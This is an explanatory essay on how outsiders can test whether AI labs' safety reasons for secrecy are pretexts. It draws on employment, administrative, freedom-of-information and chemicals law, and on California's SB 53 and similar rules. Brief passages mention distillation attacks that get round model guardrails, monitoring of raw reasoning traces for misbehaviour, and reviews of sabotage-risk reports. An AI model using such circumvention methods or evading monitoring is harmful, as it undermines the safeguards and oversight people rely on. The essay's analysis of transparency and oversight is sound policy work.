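# How outsiders can test whether AI labs' safety reasons for secrecy are pretexts

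## What a pretext is and what AI labs keep secret

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep much of what they know about those models secret, often citing safety. Secrecy also protects them from competitors, lawsuits and embarrassment, so outsiders have reason to ask whether safety is the actual motive. Courts have long dealt with similar questions. When a worker claims that an employer's stated reason for firing them is a cover, a judge has to decide without being able to observe the employer's motive directly. Much of what judges and scholars have worked out about such cases also applies to AI.

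OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 shows the difficulty. The model writes out long working before it answers, and OpenAI chose to show users only a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave a safety reason, that staff could monitor the unedited text for signs of misbehaviour, and listed "competitive advantage" among the other factors. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training their models on its work. Hiding the working keeps rivals from training on it, whatever OpenAI's staff intended. The announcement did not state how much each factor counted.

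### A false reason and its look-alikes

A pretext is a stated reason for a decision that is not the real reason. Most American law on pretext comes from employment cases. Posner (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, gave one of the clearest statements of it in *Forrester v. Rauland-Borg Corporation*. The company had fired Ray Forrester after a coworker accused him of sexual harassment. Forrester sued for discrimination and argued that the company had investigated the complaint badly. Posner answered that the quality of the investigation did not settle the matter, because a court asks whether the employer's stated reason was its actual one, "not a good reason, but the true reason".

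Posner also calls a pretext "a deliberate falsehood", and the same court still uses similar language. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit rules Indiana worker did not prove pretext in firing* reports a later case in which the judges asked whether a company was lying or giving a phony reason. That wording suits a single boss better than a large company. The person who writes a lab's announcement may have attended none of the meetings and may believe every word of it, and the announcement can still misstate why the lab acted. An outsider can more usefully ask why the lab acted, though a court that takes Posner's phrase strictly may want proof that somebody lied.

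Of the things that resemble a pretext, a mistaken reason causes the most confusion. Posner imagines that the harassment complaint was invented, but that the employer believed it and fired Forrester only because of it. The employer would have been wrong, but its reason would not have been a pretext. Similarly, a lab that withholds a model because its staff wrongly think it could help someone make a pathogen has made a factual error, not given a pretext. Even judges can confuse the two. In *Pollard v. Rea Magnet Wire Company Inc*, the appeals court found that a trial judge had treated a mistake or irregularity as a pretext, when the judge had found only that the employer lacked good cause.

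A weak reason is another distinct case, in which the facts may be right but the argument from them is poor. Several courts had said that a worker could prove pretext by showing that the stated reason was "insufficient to motivate" the firing. Posner wanted courts to stop using that phrase. If it means that the reason did not motivate the employer, it adds nothing to the definition of pretext. If it means that the reason should not have motivated the employer, it is wrong, because people do act on bad reasons. A weak argument is still some evidence of pretext, because the weaker it is, the harder it is to believe that careful people acted on it.

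Mixed motives and incomplete explanations can also be mistaken for pretexts, and they tend to occur together. A decision has mixed motives when both safety and competition influenced it, and a lab's explanation is incomplete when it mentions safety but omits competition. OpenAI's 2024 post described a decision with mixed motives and named the commercial one, so on its face it was neither incomplete nor a pretext. If the post had mentioned only monitoring, it would have been incomplete, and perhaps misleading, but not a pretext as long as monitoring had contributed to the decision. A stated reason is a pretext if it contributed nothing. Posner treats a factor as a pretext if it was "present to the mind" of the employer but did not induce the decision. Similarly, a danger that somebody raised at a meeting but that changed nobody's vote was not the reason for a lab's decision, even if the press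 release says it was.

Mixed motives are probably common in AI, because the same act can threaten both public safety and a lab's income. For example, *Protecting the Trace*, a paper on defences against copying, describes third parties who use a single method to get round a model's guardrails and misappropriate its capabilities.

Showing that the stated reason is false also doesn't show what the true reason is. Posner notes that an employer may lie to conceal something discreditable but unrelated to discrimination. Similarly, a critic who disproves a lab's safety reason has not yet proved that the lab was protecting its profits, because it might have been afraid of a lawsuit or ashamed of its testing.

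### Weights, reasoning traces and technical details

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces (APIs), to models that anyone may download together with their code and data. A lab that withholds weights has chosen one of these levels, and to justify that choice on safety grounds, it has to explain why it did not choose the next more open one.

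Much of what people do with downloaded weights is useful. Researchers test the model for flaws, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data to anyone, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it to them. But malicious users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, or study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Competitors would also get a free copy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

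A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Traces are commercially valuable because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or traces of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest labs. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) reports that companies typically obscure the full trace from users, and warns that a copied model may have the abilities without the safety measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same argument, and by November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* was treating exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a trace can also contain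 information that the model kept out of its final answer.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning traces and need them to follow what an automated process is doing, since the traces often give the first sign that it has gone wrong. This is also a safety argument, but in favour of disclosure.

The technical details of a model include its architecture and size, training data, computing budget and training methods. A rival could use them to avoid months of failed experiments. An author could learn whether a lab had trained on their books, and a scientist could check whether the training data included the questions on which a model later scored well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what companies publish. It scored 13 companies on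 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be because the index changed many of its questions and added new companies, but some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

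Labs can withhold weights and technical details independently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full data recipe that the usual definition of open source AI requires. A company that has released a model's weights can hardly justify withholding the data recipe by saying that the model is too dangerous to share. It may have another good reason, such as private information in the data. Outsiders therefore have to test the reason for withholding each kind of material separately.

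The table sets the usual safety reasons beside four rival motives: competition, legal liability, reputation and cost.

| Withheld | Safety reason usually offered | Rival motives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies | Competition: rivals get an expensive model free. Liability: claims over what others do with altered copies. Reputation: outsiders find flaws. Cost: the lab has to test for tampering before release |
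| Reasoning traces | Others could copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards; staff need unedited text to monitor | Competition: distillation. Liability: a plaintiff could quote the text. Reputation: the text may be offensive or foolish. Cost: slight, since the summary shown instead also costs money |
| Technical details | Others could build an equally capable model or get round the safeguards | Competition: rivals copy the methods. Liability: copyright claims over training data. Reputation: thin testing, heavy energy use. Cost: staff time to compile and check figures |

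Liability is a plausible motive for secrecy. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, and a lab that publishes a list of its training data may give evidence to the next plaintiff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers reputation and cost. It studies models that labs use internally, and lists concerns that disclosure could expose working methods to competitors, help people evade safeguards, draw unwelcome attention from regulators and require expensive repeated testing. The paper argues that labs can meet most of these concerns by publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. The exception is embarrassment, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. A lab's response to confidential review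 therefore gives outsiders a first clue. A lab worried about misuse should accept a confidential reader much more readily than publication, while a lab worried about its conduct coming to light may resist both.

### What outsiders can demand, and when a lab owes them the truth

An outsider is anyone without free access to a lab's files, and some outsiders have far more power than others. A judge can order a lab to produce documents, but only in a case that somebody has brought. Regulators can demand what their statutes allow. Customers have the rights in their contracts, which large buyers, unlike ordinary subscribers, may be able to negotiate. Journalists depend on leaks, interviews and public filings, and members of the public see what the lab discloses by choice or because the law requires it.

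Researchers can only ask labs for information. Wan and colleagues invited companies to submit reports on their own practices. Most did, but some key companies did not, and the team had to gather the information on six of the 13 by hand. Outsiders can learn more when a lab agrees to give them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, existing internal documents and answered its questions about the risks of Anthropic's models. Such agreements are less useful for testing a lab with something to hide, because the lab can decline them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" policy that would strengthen the weaker outsiders through disclosure rules, legal protection for independent evaluators and protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

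A private company has no general legal duty to give its true reasons for keeping something secret, or to give any reasons at all. American federal agencies are in a different position, since they must explain their decisions and a court can set aside a decision that rests on a contrived explanation. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. A duty to be truthful, or a penalty for being false, does arise in particular places:

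- Disclosure statutes. California's SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and send the state quarterly summaries, according to Charnock and colleagues, who list New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as further sources of reporting duties. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it has a clause on redaction, the removal of passages before publication.
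- Consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. A false safety claim can fall under it if the claim would matter to a reasonable customer's choice, which is easier to show for "this product is safer" than for "this is why we hide the traces".
- Securities law. A company that sells shares, even privately, may not mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Silence alone does not usually break the main American anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can, so an incomplete reason carries a risk here that it does not carry in a blog post.
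- Antitrust law. When a dominant firm shuts out rivals and pleads a business justification such as safety, American courts ask whether the justification is a pretext. The penalty attaches to the exclusion, and the false reason removes a defence.
- Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It creates no duty to explain anything to the public, but it can bring out what the lab's staff wrote to one another before the announcement.

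A lab therefore often faces less legal risk if it says nothing than if it gives a reason. Strict penalties for false reasons could encourage labs to stay silent unless another rule requires them to speak.

### From motive to test

Proof that a lab withheld a model's weights only to protect its revenue would not show whether the weights are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model much more easily than from a closed one. Both facts hold whatever the lab's motives. A lab can withhold dangerous weights out of greed or harmless ones out of sincere concern. A finding of pretext should affect how far people trust the lab's next unsupported claim, and it strengthens the case for letting an independent reviewer examine the material. The decision to publish should depend on the consequences,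 and confidential disclosure to a regulator may answer the complaint without publication.

The test of motive follows a fixed order. The outsider first records the claim: the lab's own words, their date, and exactly what the lab is withholding. The outsider then establishes who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence on a point or lose on it, and how strong that evidence must be. The next step is to gather the evidence, by legal compulsion where the law allows and from public sources where it does not. Some of it will concern history, such as when each reason appeared and whether safety came up before anyone objected. Some will concern conduct, above all whether the lab treats similar dangers alike. Other evidence will show how closely the secrecy matches the danger that the lab describes. Last, the outsider weighs the evidence by asking how much more probable each piece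 would be if the reason were a pretext than if it were sincere, while allowing that both safety and money may have motivated the secrecy.

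## Putting the lab's stated reason on record

An outsider who wants to test a lab's reason for secrecy needs to write it down first, because the reason may change. If someone objects to one justification, the lab can offer another, and after a few rounds it is hard to tell which one led to the original decision. American courts have the same problem with federal agencies, and they deal with it by holding an agency to the reason it gave when it acted.

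### Why courts fix the reason first

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, from 1943. While a utility holding company was reorganising, its managers bought shares in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other shareholders could. The SEC said earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The SEC's lawyers also cited the agency's experience of such reorganisations. That experience might well have justified the order, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court added that agencies' explanations did not need to be polished, but the grounds on which they had acted had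 to be able to support what they did.

The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court four years later. The SEC had reconsidered and reached the same result with a new justification, and this time the Court upheld the order. An agency can therefore keep its decision and change its reason, but it has to decide again and defend the new reason openly.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) applies a similar rule to evidence. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had rejected an application to open a bank in a South Carolina town. His short letter said the applicants had not shown a need for it. An appeals court wanted a trial judge to hear the facts afresh. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a judge should review such a decision on the record the official already had, not on a new one made in court. If the letter explained too little for the judge to review the decision, the judge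 could ask the Comptroller for a fuller explanation of the original decision. If the existing record did not support his reason, the application had to go back to him.

*Chenery* prevents an agency's lawyers from swapping a weak reason for a better one. *Camp* prevents the agency from commissioning a study after somebody sues and presenting it as the basis of the decision. It also prevents judges from redoing the agency's work with hindsight. Courts give after-the-fact reasons little weight because whoever writes them already knows which objections they have to answer. But in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to elaborate later on the reason it first gave, though not to add new ones.

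This rule doesn't bind private companies, and courts don't even apply it to every part of government. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeals courts affirm judgments that lower courts reached for the wrong reasons. The article argues that distrust of agency lawyers doesn't fully explain the stricter rule for agencies. Agencies use power delegated by Congress, which is a good reason to make them account for it, but a lab's control over its own files doesn't come from Congress. Outsiders can still adopt the part of the rule that concerns evidence, because what a lab said before anyone objected is usually a better guide to its motive than what it said afterwards.

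The dates matter for reasoning traces, for example. OpenAI hid them in 2024, citing monitoring and competitive advantage, but by 2026 it was treating them as a matter of cyber safety. The later reason may be sincere for a model released in 2026, since a lab can make a new decision with each release, as the SEC did on its second attempt. But it does not explain the 2024 decision unless documents from that time show that OpenAI's staff had it in mind. An outsider should therefore record two decisions, each with its own reason.

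### How other laws itemise secrets

Holding a lab to its stated reason achieves little if it withholds a hundred pages simply "for safety reasons." American freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, has developed ways to break such broad claims into parts.

In the early 1970s, Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked for government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The government refused and swore, in general terms, that the law exempted the reports. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington recognised that this left Vaughn unable to argue about documents only the government had read, and the judge to search through them without help. It required the government to itemise its refusal. The resulting list, now called a Vaughn index, identifies the exemption claimed for each withheld document or passage and explains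 why it applies. Agencies produce one when a requester sues, but generally do not have to when they first refuse a request.

An index entry for a lab's test report might read, "page 14, two sentences; prompts that defeated the model's filters; a reader could reuse them." This gives away little, but it lets someone check the claim by finding out whether the prompts still work, or whether they have been on a public forum for months.

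The same law requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. They must normally also mark how much they removed and under which exemption. The test report could omit the prompts and keep the success rate. This duty helps against a common form of overclaiming, in which one dangerous paragraph is used to justify withholding the whole chapter. It has limits, because some passages make no sense without the sensitive words, and a skilled reader can sometimes work out a missing detail from what remains.

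Until Congress changed the law in 2016, an agency could also withhold a harmless document simply because it fell into an exempt category. Now the agency must reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a dispute over files on FBI agents who had posed as journalists, the FBI argued that disclosure could discourage frank discussion among officials. The appeals court in Washington required a concrete account of how releasing these particular documents would do so. Similarly, a lab that withholds a text because it concerns biological weapons has only named a category, and it still has to explain what a reader could do with the text that they could not do before.

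Chemicals law is a closer model for AI, because there the companies make the claims. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress strengthened in 2016, a manufacturer that asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep information secret must usually substantiate that claim when it submits the information. It must state that it protects the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that it has a reasonable basis for expecting substantial competitive harm, and that it reasonably believes rivals could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering. It must also certify that all this is true. A company that conceals a chemical's identity must supply a generic name that still describes the chemical's structure.

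The protection generally expires after ten years unless the company substantiates the claim again. The EPA must review most claims that conceal a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, and it rejects some. The Act gives far less protection to health and safety studies than to manufacturing processes, so the public can often read what a company knows about a chemical's harms without learning how to make the chemical. A comparable rule for AI would separate a lab's safety test results from its training methods, but the line would be harder to draw because some results would reveal weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

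Neither law tests motive, so a claim made in bad faith can pass if the information really is sensitive, and a sincere claim can fail. The tests still help someone looking for pretext, because they make an organisation commit, item by item, to statements specific enough to compare with its later conduct.

### What AI laws let a lab remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Act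 gives no official a routine right to read that text. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, would have to ask for it or use general powers of investigation. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports of serious incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, but these are separate from the redacted documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature passed a first version in June 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, including the grounds for redaction and the duty to describe and justify what is redacted. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reports that the first version would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted safety protocol. SB 53 has no such provision. The amendments replaced most of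 the first version and placed oversight in a new office of the Department of Financial Services, so the 2025 access clause does not show what officials can demand now.

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, regulators see more than the public does. The code offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, roughly those that could cause harm on a very large scale, give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety framework. They also give it an unredacted report on each such model, except for anything national security law requires them to remove. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code does not require a public list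 of what they left out.

A journalist in California can therefore often see that a passage is missing and read the lab's stated reason, but can't count on any official having read the passage itself. In Europe an official can read nearly everything, but the public may not know that a passage exists. California's rule provides a better record for testing a stated reason, although an official reading under the European rule is better informed.

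### Whether anyone should check

Before SB 53 became law, Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, wrote about bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. His main criticism was that nobody had to verify a redaction. Companies had to give reasons for redactions, but the bills set no standard for a sufficient reason. In three of the states, officials could request the full text, but the bills didn't require them to and gave no instructions for what to do if they disagreed with a redaction. Michigan and Illinois would have required an annual outside audit, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the company, with much else to examine, would want to argue about trade secrets.

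The criticism still applies to SB 53 as enacted. A deliberately false justification might violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody would first have to suspect that it was false. The redaction clause also does not provide for the independent verification that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended to the state's governor.

Hattingh identifies two problems with trade secret claims. A trade secret can be almost any information that is valuable because it is secret, and a company may stretch that definition to hide something for less respectable reasons. The second problem is that the public may need information that is a genuine trade secret. Hattingh imagines a lab inventing an efficient safety test that any rival could copy after hearing the basic idea. The lab could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test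 was any good.

He proposes two remedies, a public-interest exception and a procedure for challenging redactions. Under the exception, a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Under the procedure, companies would send their redactions and justifications to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company and considering other ways to disclose the information. The company would then publish a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already include a similar procedure, which lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

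For detecting pretexts, the challenge procedure matters more than the public-interest exception. Hattingh considers the exception more important, partly because a state that promises secrecy now may give companies a constitutional claim to it later. But his exception would still let a company redact the same passage on grounds of public safety. A lab with a commercial motive would then have a new incentive to claim a safety motive, and without a challenge procedure nobody could contest that claim.

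There is a serious case for deferring to labs instead. They know their own weaknesses better than an attorney general's staff does, and a mistaken order to publish cannot be undone. Each additional reader is another person who could leak the text, and a full justification can disclose the information it is meant to protect. Labs also choose much of what goes into a safety report. If every redaction leads to a dispute, their staff may write less, and an omission, unlike a redaction, leaves no mark on the page.

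The available evidence offers some support for deferring to labs. METR (2025) read the unredacted draft of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

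The labels were less exact than the redactions. Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property. METR broadly agreed, but noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have written "public safety and operational security". That stated reason was therefore incomplete, but nothing in the review suggests it was a pretext. METR also received other information in private correspondence, and did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it in the report.

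These findings come from one company, which invited the reviewer in. They are also poor evidence for leaving redactions unchecked, because METR could vouch for the redactions only after reading the redacted passages. The confidential review also caught the loose labels.

Anthropic has written a version of this arrangement into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy allows the company to redact reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. Outside reviewers see a version of the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They say publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons and whether the redactions affect any disagreement they have with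 the report. But the policy requires this review only when a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the redactions are too extensive for a reader to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can also request a review.

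A case from August 2026 shows how much depends on that discretion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its new risk report. The company had asked an instance of its model Claude, with access to internal documents, to review the draft. Claude considered the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models behave, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic printed the objection but kept the redaction, and the trust had not asked for an outside review. Claude is hardly an independent judge of its maker, as it acknowledged, but its objection follows from the rule on separable parts, and a reviewer with access could settle it by trying to write the abstracted version.

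### The claim sheet

Most outsiders have no such access, but they can still set out a lab's claim in the form that a Vaughn index or a chemicals filing would require, and see how much of the required information the lab has provided. The record has nine entries and fits on one page. The first four preserve what the lab said, and the other five make the claim specific enough that evidence could contradict it.

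The example in the table comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The public version of Appendix 7.7 shows only the words "Appendix redacted" and a footnote.

| Entry | What to write down | Appendix 7.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Item withheld | The exact passage, file or feature, and what the lab published around it | The whole appendix, including its title. It stands between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights |
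| Exact words | The justification, copied without paraphrase | "This redaction is for public safety considerations." |
| Speaker | Who gave the reason, and whether they took part in the decision | Anthropic as a company; no named person |
| Date | When the lab gave the reason and, if known, when it decided | February 2026; no separate date for the decision |
| Danger named | The harm that the lab expects from disclosure | "Public safety"; no particular harm |
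| Causal path | The steps from a reader seeing the item to somebody suffering the harm | None given |
| Who must not see it | The readers the lab is worried about, and any it would trust | The public, by implication; no particular group |
| For how long | An end date, or an event that would end the secrecy | None given |
| What would change the decision | A fact or safeguard that would lead the lab to disclose | None given |

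Whoever fills in the sheet should not fill the gaps by guesswork. The neighboring appendix concerns the theft of weights, and this one may too, but that guess does not belong on the sheet. Nor does the wording of Anthropic's general policy, under which public-safety redactions cover information that people could exploit to cause harm. That wording defines a category without explaining how this appendix belongs to it. General statements can be even vaguer. In another report under the same policy, Anthropic said it had removed text either because it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. Outsiders cannot test that explanation until they know which ground applies to which passage.

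Another redaction in the February report shows how little a lab needs to add to make its reason testable. In a list of security controls, Anthropic explains that a second employee must approve access to model weights, and it says in a footnote that it removed some content there for public safety. The stated reason is almost the same as for appendix 7.7, which gives outsiders nothing specific to test yet. But here the surrounding text makes it fairly clear what the danger is and how it could arise, since a thief who knew more about the approval system might find a way round it. An outsider can ask whether such details would really help a thief, and whether other companies publish them.

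The empty entries are not evidence that Anthropic's reason is a pretext, because a lab that had found an unrepaired weakness in its safeguards might write the same footnote as a lab hiding an embarrassing result. The entries are more useful as questions to send to the company. Does the appendix concern weapons, the theft of model weights or something else? Has anyone outside Anthropic read it, and would the company show it to a vetted specialist? Would the company publish it after fixing the problem it describes? A lab with a sincere worry can usually answer at least one of these questions without endangering anybody.

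Outsiders should record any answer on the sheet under its own date, below the original words. If Anthropic replied that the appendix describes a way past its filters, it would be elaborating on the reason it gave in February, whereas a reply that the appendix contains proprietary methods would be a new reason. Outsiders should also save a copy of each document when they find it, because labs revise their documents. METR (2026) had to publish separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and Anthropic's scaling policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July.

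## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

Once the lab's reason is on record, somebody has to show whether it was the real one. Often neither side can, because the people who made the decision wrote little down or remember it differently. The burden of proof then determines who loses. It has two parts, which the law can assign to different sides. The burden of production is a duty to put some evidence forward. The burden of persuasion is a duty to convince whoever decides, which in most American civil cases means showing that a claim is more likely true than not.

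### Employment law: the worker proves the pretext

The best-known scheme comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a general layoff. He protested that the company discriminated by race, and joined a "stall-in" in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant at rush hour. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it rejected Green's application, citing the stall-in and another protest.

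The Court set out three steps. Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a lawful reason for rejecting him. Green was then entitled to a fair chance to prove that this reason was a pretext. He could use evidence that white workers had done something as serious and kept their jobs, or evidence of how the company had treated him before and whom it usually hired, but he lost the retrial.

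The first step is useful because it rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. An outsider could similarly show that a lab used to publish the item, that no contract or privacy law prevents publication, and that the lab benefits from secrecy.

*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1981, concerned the second step. An appeals court had required the employer to prove its reasons and to prove that the people it hired were better qualified. Justice Powell, who also wrote the 1973 opinion, rejected both requirements. The employer only has to explain its reason clearly, with admissible evidence, and the worker keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. But a lawyer's assertion is not enough, and the explanation must be specific enough for the worker to contest. Anthropic's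 footnote about "public safety considerations" would probably fail that requirement.

A judge may also disbelieve the employer and still be unsure what happened. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house said it had fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe this but thought Hicks's boss might simply have disliked him. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that disbelieving the employer's reason permits a finding of discrimination but does not require one. The dissenters complained that workers would now have to disprove reasons that nobody had offered.

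*Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) limited the damage. Roger Reeves, aged 57, had worked for the company for forty years when it fired him, saying he had kept attendance records badly. A jury found age discrimination, but an appeals court overturned the verdict for lack of further proof. The Supreme Court sided with Reeves, holding that a first showing plus good evidence that the stated reason is false can be enough to find discrimination, unless the record clearly points to some other lawful reason or the proof of falsity is weak. The Court reasoned that an employer knows why it acted, so once its stated reason fails, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left.

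That inference is weaker for a lab, because competition, liability, reputation or cost could still explain the secrecy after the safety reason is discredited. But an outsider who only wants to know whether safety was a pretext needs to show only that safety did not affect the decision, which is less than Hicks had to prove.

Evidence that a lab exaggerated the danger does not by itself show that its safety reason was a pretext. Under the honest-belief rule in employment law, judges ask what the employer believed when it acted. Judge Posner illustrated this with a hypothetical false harassment complaint. American appeals courts apply the rule differently. The court in Chicago protects an employer whose belief was sincere, even if it was foolish. The court in Cincinnati held in *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998) that the employer must have reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time.

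The Cincinnati version of the rule suits outsiders better because they can use documents to check whether the lab tested the model for the danger and whether the people who made the decision read the results. A lab that withheld weights over biological risk without ever looking into that risk would lose the rule's protection, even if its concern was sincere.

### What has happened to the scheme since 2025

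The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restated the three steps. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It repeated that the first showing is "not onerous" and that the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout. Courts mostly use the scheme at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case without a trial, but the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that it applies there.

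Some justices want to reconsider this scheme. In *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, Thomas (2025), joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the Court seemed to have invented it "out of whole cloth", and listed a dozen opinions in which lower-court judges had criticised it. He thinks the steps are at most a way to order the evidence, and that judges go wrong when they treat them as the definition of discrimination.

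Thomas made a further criticism in *Ames* that matters more for AI. American employment law forbids employers to let race or sex be a motivating factor, even if other factors also counted. A worker can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason was partly true, but the third step requires the worker to prove that it was not the true reason. The scheme works best when only one of two rival explanations can be right. Labs often have mixed motives, and in those cases the scheme requires outsiders to prove too much.

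So far the Court has left the scheme in place. It refused one such case in December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*, 2025), another without comment the following month (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026), and another in October 2026 (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). But lower courts are loosening the scheme. In December 2025, a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a worker who fails the three steps can still reach trial if the evidence as a whole supports the claim (Mondaq, *Beyond Burden Shifting*).

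Even that approach requires some evidence. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, Duncan (2026) considered a chain of repair shops that franchises only to Christians and had refused a Jewish applicant. The applicant relied on a statute that covers race but not religion, so he argued that the religious policy hid ethnic discrimination. Duncan wrote that any evidence of a façade would have sent the case to a jury. He found none, and the franchisees included ethnic Jews who were Christians. Outsiders testing a lab should likewise use the three steps to order their questions, then judge all the evidence together.

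### Retaliation law: would it have happened anyway?

Courts handle mixed motives more directly when an official punishes somebody for speaking. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to renew teacher Fred Doyle's contract. Its letter cited his obscene gestures to pupils and his call to a radio station about a dress code, but only the call was constitutionally protected. The Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that the protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board then had to prove that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without that speech. This second step prevented a teacher who would have lost his job anyway from keeping it because he had also engaged in protected speech. The board later proved that it would have made the same decision.

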